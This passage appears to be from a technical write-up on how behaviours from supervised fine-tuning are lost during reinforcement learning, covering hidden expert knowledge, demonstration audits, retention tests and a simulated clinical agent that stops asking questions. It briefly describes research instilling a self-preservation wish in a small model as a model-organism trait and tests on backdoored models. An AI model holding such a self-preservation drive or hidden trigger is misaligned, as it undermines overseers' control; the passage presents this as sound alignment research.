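| Choosing A again | 98% | 33% |
| The second failure | 95% | 20% |

Two failures should have lowered the learner's confidence in folder A. Under the first rule, they instead raise it above its starting level, and every further failure in A will raise it more. As a result, the learner has a 75% chance of trying A again after the first failure, compared with 37% if it had updated correctly.

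Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. When a learner loses on a machine, it should cut the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, to a third of what they were. But if it also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double after a loss. Over 20 rounds, two of the three learners that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine. One of them played the same wrong machine 19 times, though only five of the 20 rounds paid out. All three learners that updated correctly ended up playing mostly the best machine. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the effect, but the doubling follows from the probabilities alone.

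More demonstrations do not solve the problem when the expert acts on information the learner cannot see. Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner sees the state the expert acts on. Without that, a learner can predict the expert's trajectories perfectly and still go wrong once it starts to act. Ortega and colleagues also found no general way to fix this from recorded demonstrations alone, because a recording does not show what the expert would have done after the learner's choice.

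Their solution resembles DAgger, with an expert who knows $\theta$ labelling the learner's own states, but it is meant to handle hidden information. In practice, though, an expert who knows where the file is has no reason to search, so its labels never include a search. Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer has the same problem.

This matters less when the environment quickly reveals what the expert knew. If the learner lists a directory and sees where the file is, an earlier guess about its location hardly matters. The danger is greatest in tasks where feedback is weak or ambiguous.

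People often make the related claim that training a model on factual answers it does not know teaches it to make things up. A human writer who knows when a small town was founded gives the year. If the model does not know the year, SFT still trains it to give a specific, confident answer. The model may memorise that one fact, or it may learn more generally to supply a year whenever someone asks for one. Ortega and colleagues address the next step, in which an invented year is already in the context and the model builds on it as if an informed writer had put it there. Their argument does not show that SFT causes the invention.

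A developer can test that part directly. Before training, the developer asks the model each question in the dataset several times and separates the facts it answers correctly from those it never does. One copy of the model is then trained on the known facts, and a second copy on an equal number of unknown facts in the same format. If the second copy gives more false answers to new questions and answers "I don't know" less often, the unknown facts are a likely cause. The two sets of questions should cover similar topics, because obscure facts may differ from familiar ones in other ways.

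### A style that the learner reasons badly in

A demonstrator's writing style can harm the student even when the demonstrator had no special knowledge and made no unusual mistakes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* tests this in experiments meant to give Qwen3.5-4B two traits, concern for animal welfare and a wish to preserve itself. Either GPT-4.1 or the student rewrote the same GPT-4.1 responses. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites.

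Teacher quality does not seem to explain the difference. Rewrites by the stronger Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, preserved it about as well as the student's own. However, the student's rewrites produced weaker versions of both traits.

The experiment builds on earlier work that looked for the cause of such losses by training several open models on other models' answers to general chat prompts. The trained models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, where each answer is a single token. Some did much worse on maths problems that need long reasoning, even though the training data contained few maths questions. Removing those questions made no difference.

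The first of four possible explanations is that the students learned to imitate a weaker teacher. That could be part of it, but Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than the Qwen models.

Training on text that is improbable for the student is not enough to cause the harm. The researchers tested whether such text does damage because fitting it requires large and erratic changes. They trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher, which were less predictable for the student than the chat answers but did much less damage. Among the chat datasets, too, improbability was only weakly related to the loss. The lists do not show what else is needed to cause the harm, since they differ from chat answers in almost every respect, including their length and lack of reasoning.

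The third explanation was that SFT had in effect added noise to the model's weights, which should make it worse everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained one student on an equal mix of two modes, labelled A and B in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The student learned from its own answers in mode A and the teacher's in mode B. Afterwards its mathematics was worse only in mode B, whereas general damage to the weights would have made it worse in both. The result held for most students, but when the researchers updated all the weights of Llama 70B, instead of a small set of added ones, it got worse in both modes.

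The remaining explanation, which they favour, is that the student reasons in an unfamiliar style and is bad at it. Its earlier RL had trained it to solve problems in its own style. Most students recovered most of their accuracy after a small amount of training on their own old answers to ordinary chat prompts. Starting a Qwen student's solution with a passage written by its earlier version also helped. In terms of effective support, the loss was mainly one of reachability, because the student could still take the right steps in contexts written in its own style, but its rollouts no longer reached those contexts.

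Each of these results could be explained in other ways, and the researchers consider most of them weak evidence on their own. The quick recovery is the most persuasive, because a few generic chat answers could hardly have retaught the model mathematics. *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft* starts from the same idea, that the capabilities are suppressed but still present. It tests changes to this kind of training on models with backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), and some of the changes removed the bad behaviour with much less loss of capability.

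Training settings also affect how much general capability a model loses. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce this loss when SFT uses specialised data. A developer who sees a drop after training on a teacher's text should therefore try a lower rate before concluding that the text caused it.

### Auditing a demonstration set

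An audit can begin with the corrections in a sample of demonstrations. For each one, the developer notes what went wrong, who made the mistake and how the demonstrator noticed it. The learner then attempts the same tasks, and the developer sorts its mistakes in the same way. If the learner mostly searches in the wrong folder, for example, while the demonstrations mostly repair typing errors, they contain plenty of correction but little that the learner can use. The results of Kumar and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison after a short pilot run, even if the mistakes in the demonstrations were the learner's own.

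The demonstrator's knowledge is harder to see because the text often leaves it out. The developer should find out whether the demonstrator had the reference answer, earlier sessions on the same codebase, or longer instructions than the learner will get. Filtering can unintentionally have a similar effect. If a teacher guesses among four folders and the developer keeps only the successful trajectories, every guess in the dataset will be right.

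The demonstrator's tools also need to be compared in detail with the learner's. A demonstrator with a web browser may write that it has confirmed a version number. A learner without a browser can imitate that sentence without being able to look up the number. A demonstrated step can also become unworkable if the learner's tools display less of a file or give a command less time to run.

The developer can then measure how probable the text is under the learner. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use the average negative log-probability per token, where $\pi_0$ is the model before SFT and $|y|$ the number of tokens in the demonstration:

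$$\ell(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They trained a rewriter to lower this value while keeping the solutions correct and varied. Ordinary SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 17% to 19% across three models, while SFT on the rewritten data lowered it by 4.5% to 7.4%. The rewriter also checked the reasoning and encouraged variety, so more probable text may not explain the whole difference.

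The average negative log-probability per token is a useful first screen, but it can hide the tokens that matter most. Suppose the learner gives 495 tokens of a 500-token demonstration a probability of 0.9 and the other five a probability of 0.001. The average is about 0.17. A demonstration in which every token has a probability of 0.8 has a worse average, 0.22, although it may differ only slightly from the learner's own phrasing. The five improbable tokens could be a file path that the demonstrator had no visible way of knowing.

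The developer can separately measure the probability the learner assigns to tokens where the demonstrator makes a decision, such as choosing a file path. If one is very improbable, the developer can add information the learner may lack, such as a list of files, to the context and measure again. If the probability of the path rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the demonstration probably depended on that list. The developer can then give the learner the list or replace the step with a search that finds the file.

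If the probability stays low, the demonstrator may be doing something the learner has not yet learned to do. Such steps are often the reason for using demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues point out that off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce alone. Removing or reweighting demonstrations based on their probability would discard some of these steps along with the ones that only an informed demonstrator could take.

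## Measuring whether a behaviour survives the handoff

Auditing the demonstrations shows which behaviours are at risk, but a developer has to sample rollouts to find out whether the model has kept them. Sampling starts before RL, because the developer can't sample from a checkpoint after the training run has overwritten it.

### Setting up the comparison

The behaviour first needs a definition that a grader can apply to a rollout, with the state and the action as separate events. For the file-checking agent, the state could be that the settings file's path has appeared in the context but the agent has not yet read the file. The action would be opening the file before editing it. If the agent never finds the file, the rollout did not reach the state. Counting only the first time each rollout reaches the state keeps long rollouts from carrying extra weight.

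A script can find both events in the log of tool calls. Vaguer behaviours, such as admitting doubt when the evidence is thin, need a person or a judge model to grade them, and grading errors make real changes look smaller. If a judge misses 10% of real cases and wrongly reports the behaviour in 5% of the rollouts that lack it, a fall from 48% to 12% will look like a fall from 46% to 15%, and a behaviour that has vanished will still score 5%. Checking the judge against hand-labelled rollouts from both checkpoints helps, as does hiding which checkpoint produced each one.

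The prompts, template and sampling settings should stay the same for every checkpoint. The prompts should also resemble those seen in deployment, because effective support depends on the prompt distribution, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

The template matters because a formatting failure can look like a lost behaviour. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests base models by giving them a transcript that stops partway through a coding task. With a neutral cue, 48% of one checkpoint's outputs continued the transcript as prose instead of acting, and more than half of those contained an invented tool result or user message. Explicitly telling the model to make one edit did not fix this, and it also changes the test from whether the model edits the file unprompted to whether it can do so when told. Evaluations should therefore separately count outputs that the grader cannot parse.

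Sampling settings can make a behaviour disappear from the data. *The Invisible Leash* uses a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. In a choice between two tokens, these settings remove any option with an original probability below about 15%. If RL cut an option from 20% to 10%, its measured rate would fall from about 9% to zero. It is worth sampling both at temperature 1 without truncation, to measure the policy itself, and at the deployment settings, to measure what users will get.

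The developer needs the model from before SFT, the final SFT checkpoint (which is also step 0 of RL), several checkpoints from early in RL, and the final model. The early RL checkpoints matter because a behaviour can disappear quickly. In Hu and colleagues' High model, tool use dropped sharply within the first few of 32 updates. With intermediate checkpoints, the developer can also see gains that do not last. In one RL run in *The Invisible Leash*, the model could solve more questions on two maths benchmarks partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end.

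Each checkpoint then generates free rollouts from the same prompts, with live tools. The developer also cuts off some held-out demonstrations just before the action and records how often each checkpoint takes that action next. If the SFT checkpoint opens the file in 95% of these truncated demonstrations but in only 40% of the rollouts where its own search has found the path, the behaviour has failed at the handoff. If both rates are high after SFT and the rollout rate falls later, the behaviour was lost during RL.

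### Reachability and availability

The share of rollouts that contain the behaviour is the product of reachability and availability:

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = P(\text{state reached}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{state reached})$$

Suppose a developer runs one rollout on each of 200 prompts. The SFT checkpoint finds the unread settings file in 60% of its rollouts and opens it in 80% of those, so the behaviour appears in 48% of rollouts. After RL it appears in only 12%. The model could be finding the file less often, in 15% of rollouts, and still opening it in 80% of those, or it could be finding the file as often as before but opening it in only 20% of those rollouts.

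| Checkpoint | State reached | Action taken once there | Rollouts with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 120 of 200 (60%) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 48% |
| After RL, if reachability fell | 30 of 200 (15%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 12% |
| After RL, if availability fell | 120 of 200 (60%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 12% |

If reachability fell, the agent may have learned to create a new settings file that overrides the old one. It then rarely looks for the old file but still reads it if the file turns up. If availability fell, the agent finds the file as often as before but changes it with a search-and-replace command without opening it. Training the agent to open files it finds would help only in the second case.

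Counting both events separates these cases as long as the state covers similar contexts before and after RL. It may not, because its definition groups many different contexts. The 30 rollouts that still reach the file could be the easiest ones, or their contexts could have become longer and more confusing.

The distance a model's contexts have moved from the base model's cannot by itself predict what the model retains. Nie sampled rollouts on fixed prompts and compared the wording of their contexts with the base model's. The harsh SFT run and a student trained by on-policy distillation from the model it produced had moved almost the same distance (0.01093 and 0.01092 on his scale). Yet the first kept 83% of the base model's score on two general tests, and the second kept 95%. The measure of wording is crude, but these two examples are enough to establish the point.

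### The prefix-swap test

A prefix swap puts both checkpoints in the same contexts. The developer takes the SFT checkpoint's rollouts, cuts each one off when it first reaches the state, and has the RL checkpoint continue from there. In the reverse test, the SFT checkpoint continues from the RL checkpoint's contexts. In the example, the ideal results would be as follows, where each figure is the share of continuations in which the agent opens the file.

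| What changed during RL | SFT model, SFT contexts | RL model, SFT contexts | SFT model, RL contexts | RL model, RL contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent reaches the state | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| What the agent does in the state | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| What the contexts contain | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows why to test both directions. The agent still finds the file in 60% of its rollouts, but its searches now print a long fragment of the file, and both models act as if the fragment were enough. In a simple count, this would look like lost availability, even though the RL checkpoint behaves as before in the old contexts.

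The swap also helps when the RL checkpoint reaches the state less often. Its own rollouts then give only 30 chances to observe the action, compared with 120 in the SFT checkpoint's rollouts.

For agents, the developer has to restore the environment as well as the text. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) describes a procedure for this, built to study systems that switch between models during a coding task. It starts a fresh container, re-executes the recorded actions, gives the new model the recorded message history and lets it finish the task. Return codes matched the originals for 99.99% of the 11,702 re-executed actions, so the environments were probably restored correctly.

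Each switch had a control in which the original model continued from its own context. These controls were necessary because, even at temperature 0, where a model should repeat itself, a 4B model departed from its earlier run in more than 90% of cases and a 14B model in about half. The two models ran in different numerical formats, which may account for much of that difference. In a prefix swap, the equivalent control has the SFT checkpoint continue from its own contexts. It should open the file in about 80% of them, as before. If it doesn't, cutting or restoring the contexts has probably changed something.

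Reusing recorded rollouts to save money is unreliable because the old tool results usually no longer apply once a different model takes over. Gonuguntla found that about three quarters of early switches immediately produced a different action, and only 3% to 8% of the recorded states after those switches were still valid. A behaviour that takes several steps to appear therefore has to be measured in a live environment. If the next action alone shows whether the behaviour survived, the developer can sample that action from the model, given the recorded text, without running a container.

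The continuing model also picks up the style of the context it inherits, as Gonuguntla acknowledges. An RL checkpoint may open the settings file because the first half of the transcript shows an agent opening every file. The swap would then overstate how readily the checkpoint takes that action in its own rollouts. A rough check is to compare contexts that reach the state early with those that reach it late, since late ones contain more of the other model's work. In Gonuguntla's experiments, later switches changed less of what followed, though much of the work was already done by then.

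Who writes the context can matter in training too. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) compares four datasets for training a 9B model. The same teacher wrote every continuation, and only the author of the preceding context varied. The model solved 33.3% of tasks after training with contexts it had written itself and 29.2% after training with contexts the teacher had written. The difference is suggestive, given three runs for each dataset and spreads of 1.4 and 2.4 points.

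### Sampling error and thresholds

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent rollouts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points for the 48% rate and 2.3 points for the 12% rate. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-point fall is about 28 to 44 points, so the rate almost certainly fell.

The two components are harder to estimate precisely. If reachability fell, the estimate of availability after RL is based on 24 successes in 30 rollouts, with a 95% interval from 63% to 90%. Availability could have fallen from 80% to 65% without the developer noticing.

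Repeated rollouts on the same prompt add less information than new prompts, because some prompts bring out the behaviour far more than others. With $m$ rollouts per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the standard error is $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times what it would be if all rollouts were independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5, four rollouts on each of 50 prompts give a standard error of 5.6 points for the 48% rate instead of 3.5.

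A behaviour that never appears in the sample may still exist. If its true rate is $p$, the probability that it is absent from all $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 200 rollouts without the behaviour, its rate could be as high as 1.5%. If only 30 of those rollouts reached a state where the behaviour could occur, the model might still show it almost 10% of the time in that state.

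As with occupancy, a threshold can miss a large change. With a 10% threshold, a drop from 48% to 12% does not count as support attrition, but a drop from 11% to 9% does. Sampling error can also change the result, since a behaviour with a true rate of 12% will measure below 10% in about one in six samples of size 200.

Reporting both rates with their intervals avoids this problem. A threshold is still useful as a requirement the developer sets in advance, such as requiring the agent to open at least 95% of the files it is about to edit. The requirement should reflect how much harm a failure would do.

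### Pass@k as a stand-in for support

Many studies of what RL preserves use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single answer to a question is correct with probability $s$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

The usual way to estimate it is to sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

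This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one correct answer.

With a large $k$, the measure shows whether a correct answer is still within practical reach, which is close to the idea of effective support. A program can check the answers, and nobody has to decide how to group the states. The measure also has a built-in threshold, because answers with a probability far below $1/k$ rarely appear among the $k$ samples.

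For the same reason, pass@k is poor at detecting when a behaviour has become less common but hasn't disappeared. If a behaviour's rate is the same on every prompt and falls from 48% to 12%, the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 attempts falls from over 99.9% to 87%. With 64 attempts, the chance stays above 99.9%.

*The Invisible Leash* compares an earlier and a later model question by question, using up to 8,192 answers per question for mathematics and fewer for most other subjects. It sorts the questions into four groups by whether both models, only the earlier one, only the later one, or neither produced an answer that passed the check. For the 1.5B model ProRL-v2, the counts over 3,404 questions were as follows.

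| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Solved before and after RL | 2,388 |
| Solved only before RL | 175 |
| Solved only after RL | 48 |
| Never solved | 793 |

The starting model had learned by imitating the stronger DeepSeek-R1, so this is a handoff from imitation to RL. After RL, the model could still solve 93% of the questions it could solve before, but it lost the ability to solve more than three questions for each new one it could solve. All the other models in the comparison also lost more questions than they gained, though some of the differences were tiny.

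Totals alone would miss some of this turnover. On one set of language questions, a 7B model solved 12 before RL and 12 after, but only 10 were the same. Allowing only a few attempts per question (a small $k$) can also hide losses. On a task about counting legs, ProRL got 28% of questions right with one attempt, and its starting model got 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL 30%.

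Sampling noise cannot explain the imbalance of 175 against 48, because noise alone should produce similar numbers of gains and losses. For example, if both models had a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question, the comparison would record it as lost about 23% of the time and as gained equally often.

Lucky answers are a more serious worry, and the paper acknowledges that occasional false acceptances matter with this many attempts. If faulty reasoning lands on the right answer once in 2,000 attempts, it has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 8,192. A model whose answers vary more will make more lucky guesses. RL made the final answers less varied in every comparison where the paper measured this, so some of the lost questions may be ones that the starting model answered correctly only by luck.

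Formatting can cause the reverse error. On the puzzle tasks, the starting model often gave answers in a form the checker did not expect, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. The ProRL model had trained on similar tasks and generally used the right form. The researchers therefore clarified the instructions and added extra answer processing. Without these changes, some of the apparent gains could have come from better formatting.

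Even with a perfect checker, pass@k measures whether answers are correct and gives little information about the procedure behind them. RL could replace a careful derivation with a shortcut that works on the test questions, leaving pass@k unchanged. It could also preserve the derivation but introduce an arithmetic error at the end, which would lower pass@k.

*The Invisible Leash* comes closer to measuring procedure by computing each model's perplexity on other models' written reasoning, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. On competition problems that only the starting model solved, perplexity on Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 for the starting model to 2.12 for ProRL. It also rose, from 8.76 to 14.91, on problems that neither model solved, so a rise does not identify a lost solution. Perplexity on reference text also does not show which steps ProRL takes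 in its own rollouts.

### Retention studies at the level of behaviour

Studies that follow an agent through several stages often rely on task scores. *ACLArena* (2026) reports scores in several domains and how often the agent's output has a valid format. A fine-tuning method called SDFT raised the score on multi-step search from 25.0 to 38.0, but the score on a telecom customer-service test fell from 45.9 to 21.7 and instruction following fell from 84.8 to 53.6. These losses are serious, but it is unclear from the scores which behaviour failed. The customer-service agent may have stopped looking up accounts, for example, or looked them up and then ignored the result.

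Hu and colleagues measure more of the behaviour itself, reporting separately how often rollouts contain any tool call and how many calls those that do contain. In the High model, few rollouts still used tools after RL, but those that did averaged 6.3 calls, up from 5.6 after SFT. They also had GPT-6.1-Sol judge samples of these rollouts after each stage. The table gives the judge's figures for the High model on two sets of maths questions with images.

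| Judged behaviour | MathVista, after SFT | MathVista, after RL | WeMath, after SFT | WeMath, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call was justified | 31.2% | 62.5% | 28.1% | 18.2% |
| Call used a suitable tool and arguments | 33.3% | 21.5% | 37.6% | 57.1% |
| Model used the code's output correctly | 7.7% | 41.9% | 64.3% | 58.5% |

On MathVista, the model became better at deciding when to call a tool and worse at making the call, while on WeMath the reverse happened. A single retention figure for tool use would have hidden these changes. Some of the changes may be noise, because most of the first-call percentages are consistent with samples of only 32 rollouts, which would give standard errors of up to 9 points.

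The judge also evaluated only rollouts in which the model used a tool. RL made these rollouts much rarer, so the mix of questions that led to them probably changed too. If the model had only stopped using tools on questions where they were useless, the share of justified calls would rise even if its judgement on each remaining question stayed the same. A prefix swap could distinguish better judgement from a change in the questions by testing both checkpoints just before the same tool calls.

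*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* measures both a trained trait and general ability, which can move in opposite directions. Training the student on its own earlier answers after the trait training restored its accuracy on the GPQA science questions but weakened the trait. Mixing those answers into the trait training from the start preserved both. One of the runs was a separate, older experiment, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

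Another test in that work started from one model that already had the trait and varied only how the later, harmless training updated the weights. Continuing to train the same small set of added weights eroded the trait more than training a fresh set or updating the whole model. A retention rate therefore depends on both the starting checkpoint and the later stage, so a developer who changes the RL method has to measure it again.

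## Finding out why the behaviour was lost

A retention test can show that a behaviour has become rarer, but not why. The model may never have produced the behaviour reliably when continuing its own output, or the behaviour may have been too rare in rollouts for RL to reinforce. The reward may have been higher for responses without it. Updates on other tasks may have overwritten it. The software may also have differed between sampling and training, or between one stage and the next. These causes need different repairs, and several can act at once.

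### A sequence of tests

The table lists the causes in the order in which it is cheapest to test for them.

| Cause | Signature | Deciding test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software difference | The rate changes with the template or engine while the weights stay the same, or reward collapses during RL | Run one checkpoint with both templates; repeat the RL run with matched engines | The behaviour falls just as far with matched software |
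| Never held on the model's own states | High rate on demonstrations, low rate in the SFT checkpoint's rollouts | Train one copy on its own contexts and another on more demonstrations | The SFT checkpoint already shows the behaviour in its rollouts |
| Too rare to reinforce | Almost no group of RL rollouts contains the behaviour | Make it more frequent without changing the reward | It was common when RL began |
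| Reward favoured dropping it | The behaviour declines while reward rises | Change only the reward | It declines just as fast when the reward pays for it |
| Overwritten by other tasks | It declines although rollouts that contain it score at least as well | Repeat the run without the other tasks | It declines just as fast without them |

The developer checks the software first because a template error can distort every other measurement. The developer formats one conversation with each stage's code and compares the resulting tokens. One stage may use a different system prompt, drop the reasoning from earlier turns or end a turn with a different marker. If the tokens differ, the developer runs the same checkpoint with both templates. If the behaviour returns with the old template, it was still in the weights.

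The developer next compares the SFT checkpoint's behaviour on demonstrations with its behaviour in its own rollouts. A large gap suggests stage mismatch, but too little training could also cause one. To tell which is the cause, the developer trains one copy on correct actions in contexts from its own rollouts and another on the same number of new demonstrations. If the cause is stage mismatch, the first copy should improve much more in its own rollouts. The prefix-swap test helps with later checkpoints, where both the contexts and the actions may have changed.

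The behaviour may have been lost because it was too rare in the rollouts. The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a group of GRPO rollouts contains the behaviour at least once, with the behaviour's rate in place of $s$ and the group size in place of $k$. With groups of eight, a behaviour with a rate of 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a rate of 0.1% in fewer than 1%. RL can't directly reinforce the behaviour in a group that doesn't contain it. To test this explanation, the developer can start some rollouts from saved states where the behaviour is more likely, without changing the reward. If the behaviour then becomes more common in ordinary rollouts too, rarity was the obstacle.

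To test whether the reward caused the loss, the developer can start from saved states in which the agent has just found the unread file, make it open the file in half the continuations and edit immediately in the other half, and compare the average rewards. Comparing ordinary rollouts with and without the behaviour can mislead, because an agent may check files mostly when a task is already going badly. With 1,000 continuations of each kind and a pass rate near 70%, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points. RL can amplify smaller differences than that over many thousands of rollouts, so the deciding test is a second RL run in which only the reward changes.

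If the reward is neutral or favours the behaviour, other tasks become a more likely cause. Later SFT on harmless data can erase an earlier behaviour, and RL on unrelated tasks could plausibly do the same. To test this, the developer starts two runs from the same checkpoint, one with only the behaviour's own task and one with only the other tasks. Each task should get the same number of updates as in the original run. If the other tasks overwrote the behaviour, it should survive in the first run and decline in the second.

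### A clinical agent that stopped asking questions

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, report enough results to carry out most of this diagnosis on their model. They trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical language model, to handle simulated requests for medication refills. The model can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it commits to one of five actions. The reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question.

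The model first learned from 800 demonstrations of careful questioning. It then went through 60 steps of GRPO, either with the reward above (outcome-only) or with extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz evaluated every version on 60 new cases, with 12 rollouts per case and without the extra credit.

| Model | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | High-risk support | Questions per case |
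|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | +0.386 | +0.151 | 0.00 | 2.2 |
| After SFT | +0.318 | +0.195 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| After outcome-only RL | +0.431 | +0.032 | 1.00 | 1.3 |
| After RL with credit for useful questions | +0.415 | +0.043 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

Both RL runs raised the average reward and removed most of the high-risk performance, but support stayed at 1.00. Support is the share of cases in which at least one of the 12 rollouts earns a reward within 0.03 of what an ideal agent would get. Like pass@k, it can therefore stay high when good rollouts become much rarer. If the chance that a single rollout comes that close fell from 90% to 30% on each of the seven high-risk cases, support would still be 1.00 about nine times in ten.

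Support also depends on the reward, not on the questions that led to it, so a lucky guess after one question can count as a success. Support can differ greatly from typical performance. For example, the untrained model had zero support on high-risk cases but earned more reward on them than either RL model.

Exposure bias is an unlikely explanation for the loss. The figures after SFT come from the model's own rollouts, so the model was still questioning carefully when it generated its own context. The behaviour was not rare either, since the model asked 2.8 questions on average. RL then trained the model on its own states, which should have helped if unfamiliar states had been the problem.

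The number of questions also fell in two tasks where RL started from the original model, without any SFT on the task, so a problem in the transition from SFT to RL cannot explain these declines. With outcome-only RL, the number dropped from 2.5 to 1.8 in a task about diagnosing chest and abdominal pain, and from 2.8 to 1.4 in one about choosing a dose of blood thinner.

The dosing task comes closest to the deciding test for reward pressure, because Murphy and Saenz varied only the weight of the extra credit. The agent asked 1.4 questions with no extra credit, 1.2 with a weight of 0.03, 2.7 with 0.1 and 4.1 with 0.2. Apart from the small dip at 0.03, the number of questions rose with the weight.

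The refill results suggest that the penalty for asking questions was only part of the reason the behaviour was lost. Outcome-only RL reduced questions by 1.5 per case, which added 0.045 to the average reward, but the average reward rose by 0.113. Most of the gain must have come from final decisions that scored better on common cases. The 53 cases outside the high-risk group gained about 0.15 each on average, while the high-risk cases lost 0.16. Removing the penalty might therefore not have been enough to protect the high-risk cases.

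Reward can push a model to ask fewer questions even when the best possible policy would ask more. An extra question raises the reward only if the agent uses the answer well, so a model that uses answers poorly can gain by asking less. In the diagnostic task, an ideal agent with the same reward asks 3.9 questions. In one emergency, that agent asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The outcome-only model most often asked one question, admitted the patient and earned 0.17. The test that forces an action from saved states accounts for how well the current model uses answers, because that model completes each rollout.

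Credit for useful questions delayed the loss in the refill task but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, high-risk reward was +0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it. The form of the credit may explain why it gave so little protection. With $H_t$ for the uncertainty (entropy) about the patient's condition after question $t$, $T$ for the number of questions and $\lambda$ for the weight, the total credit is

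$$\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}(H_{t-1}-H_t)=\lambda\,(H_0-H_T)$$

The agent can get most of this credit from one informative question, leaving little for the next. An alarming answer can even reduce the credit. If the probability that a patient is at high risk rises from 5% to 50%, uncertainty increases from about 0.20 to 0.69, and with the weight of 0.2 used here, the agent loses about 0.10 for asking an important question. The published results do not show how often this happened.

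The refill result comes from a single training run of each kind and only seven high-risk cases. In the diagnostic emergency above, the wrong final action alone reduced the reward by 0.75. If mistakes in the refill task carry similar penalties, one or two cases could account for the whole fall in high-risk reward. The diagnostic comparison is more reliable because Murphy and Saenz ran it three times, though its test set contains only two high-risk cases. In that comparison, average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285 with outcome-only RL and to 0.313 with the credit, while the model asked fewer questions in both.

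The patients are also simulated. They always answer truthfully, every finding is either present or absent, and the researchers chose the value of each action. This simplicity probably keeps the states the model reaches close to those in the demonstrations, so the study is a mild test of exposure bias. It is good evidence that RL can erode a behaviour that survived the handoff, but it gives little indication of how often exposure bias matters in long, messy agent tasks or how these models would perform with real patients.

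### A gap that reinforcement learning did not repair

Murphy and Saenz also tested whether RL could restore a behaviour that biased SFT data had left weak. They trained diagnostic agents on demonstrations with too few high-risk cases. When they removed all the high-risk cases, the agent never chose emergency treatment in the sampled rollouts. This fits the rarity diagnosis, because RL would have had no successful example to reinforce.

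With 30% of the high-risk demonstrations left, the agent chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled rollouts. Murphy and Saenz then trained it further in two ways. One used the credit for useful questions, and the other, decoupled RL, trained questioning and final decisions in separate updates. They tested the resulting agents on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk.

| Model | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | High-risk support | Questions per case |
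|---|---|---|---|---|
| After biased SFT | +0.337 | −0.285 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| After RL with credit | +0.236 | +0.092 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| After decoupled RL | +0.292 | +0.040 | 0.36 | 4.3 |

Both methods made the typical high-risk rollout less bad, but neither made near-ideal rollouts reliable. After RL with the credit, only two of the 14 high-risk cases had at least one near-ideal rollout in 12. The model trained with decoupled RL asked too many questions, and support on low-risk cases fell from 0.92 to 0.16.

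If the 21% rate applied to high-risk cases, about 85% of groups of eight would have contained emergency treatment, so it was not too rare within a group. But high-risk cases were themselves rare. The published batch settings imply about 240 prompts over the whole run, and if 7% were high-risk, as in the test set, training included only about 17 of them. A developer who counts how often a behaviour appears should therefore also count how many training prompts call for it.

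Reward pressure explains this result less well than it explains the refill result, because average reward fell in both runs. The extra training signals may have conflicted with the original reward, and there was no outcome-only run for comparison. Murphy and Saenz consider the repair experiment exploratory because each method again had only one run. The experiment shows that RL can fail to repair a gap even when the missing action is available, but it does not show which obstacle was decisive.

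A difference between the inference and training software may also have contributed to the loss. The rollouts came from a separate server running vLLM, a widely used inference engine. The researchers assumed that the server and the trainer gave nearly equal probabilities, so they switched off the usual correction. Reward rose in the refill task, which makes a serious training fault less likely there. Checking that assumption would be more useful in the repair experiment, where reward fell.

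### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

RL systems usually generate rollouts with a fast inference engine and compute updates with a separate training engine. Both load the same weights, but they may use different numerical precision or add numbers in a different order, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. This train-inference mismatch makes the rollouts off-policy even when the inference engine's weights are up to date.

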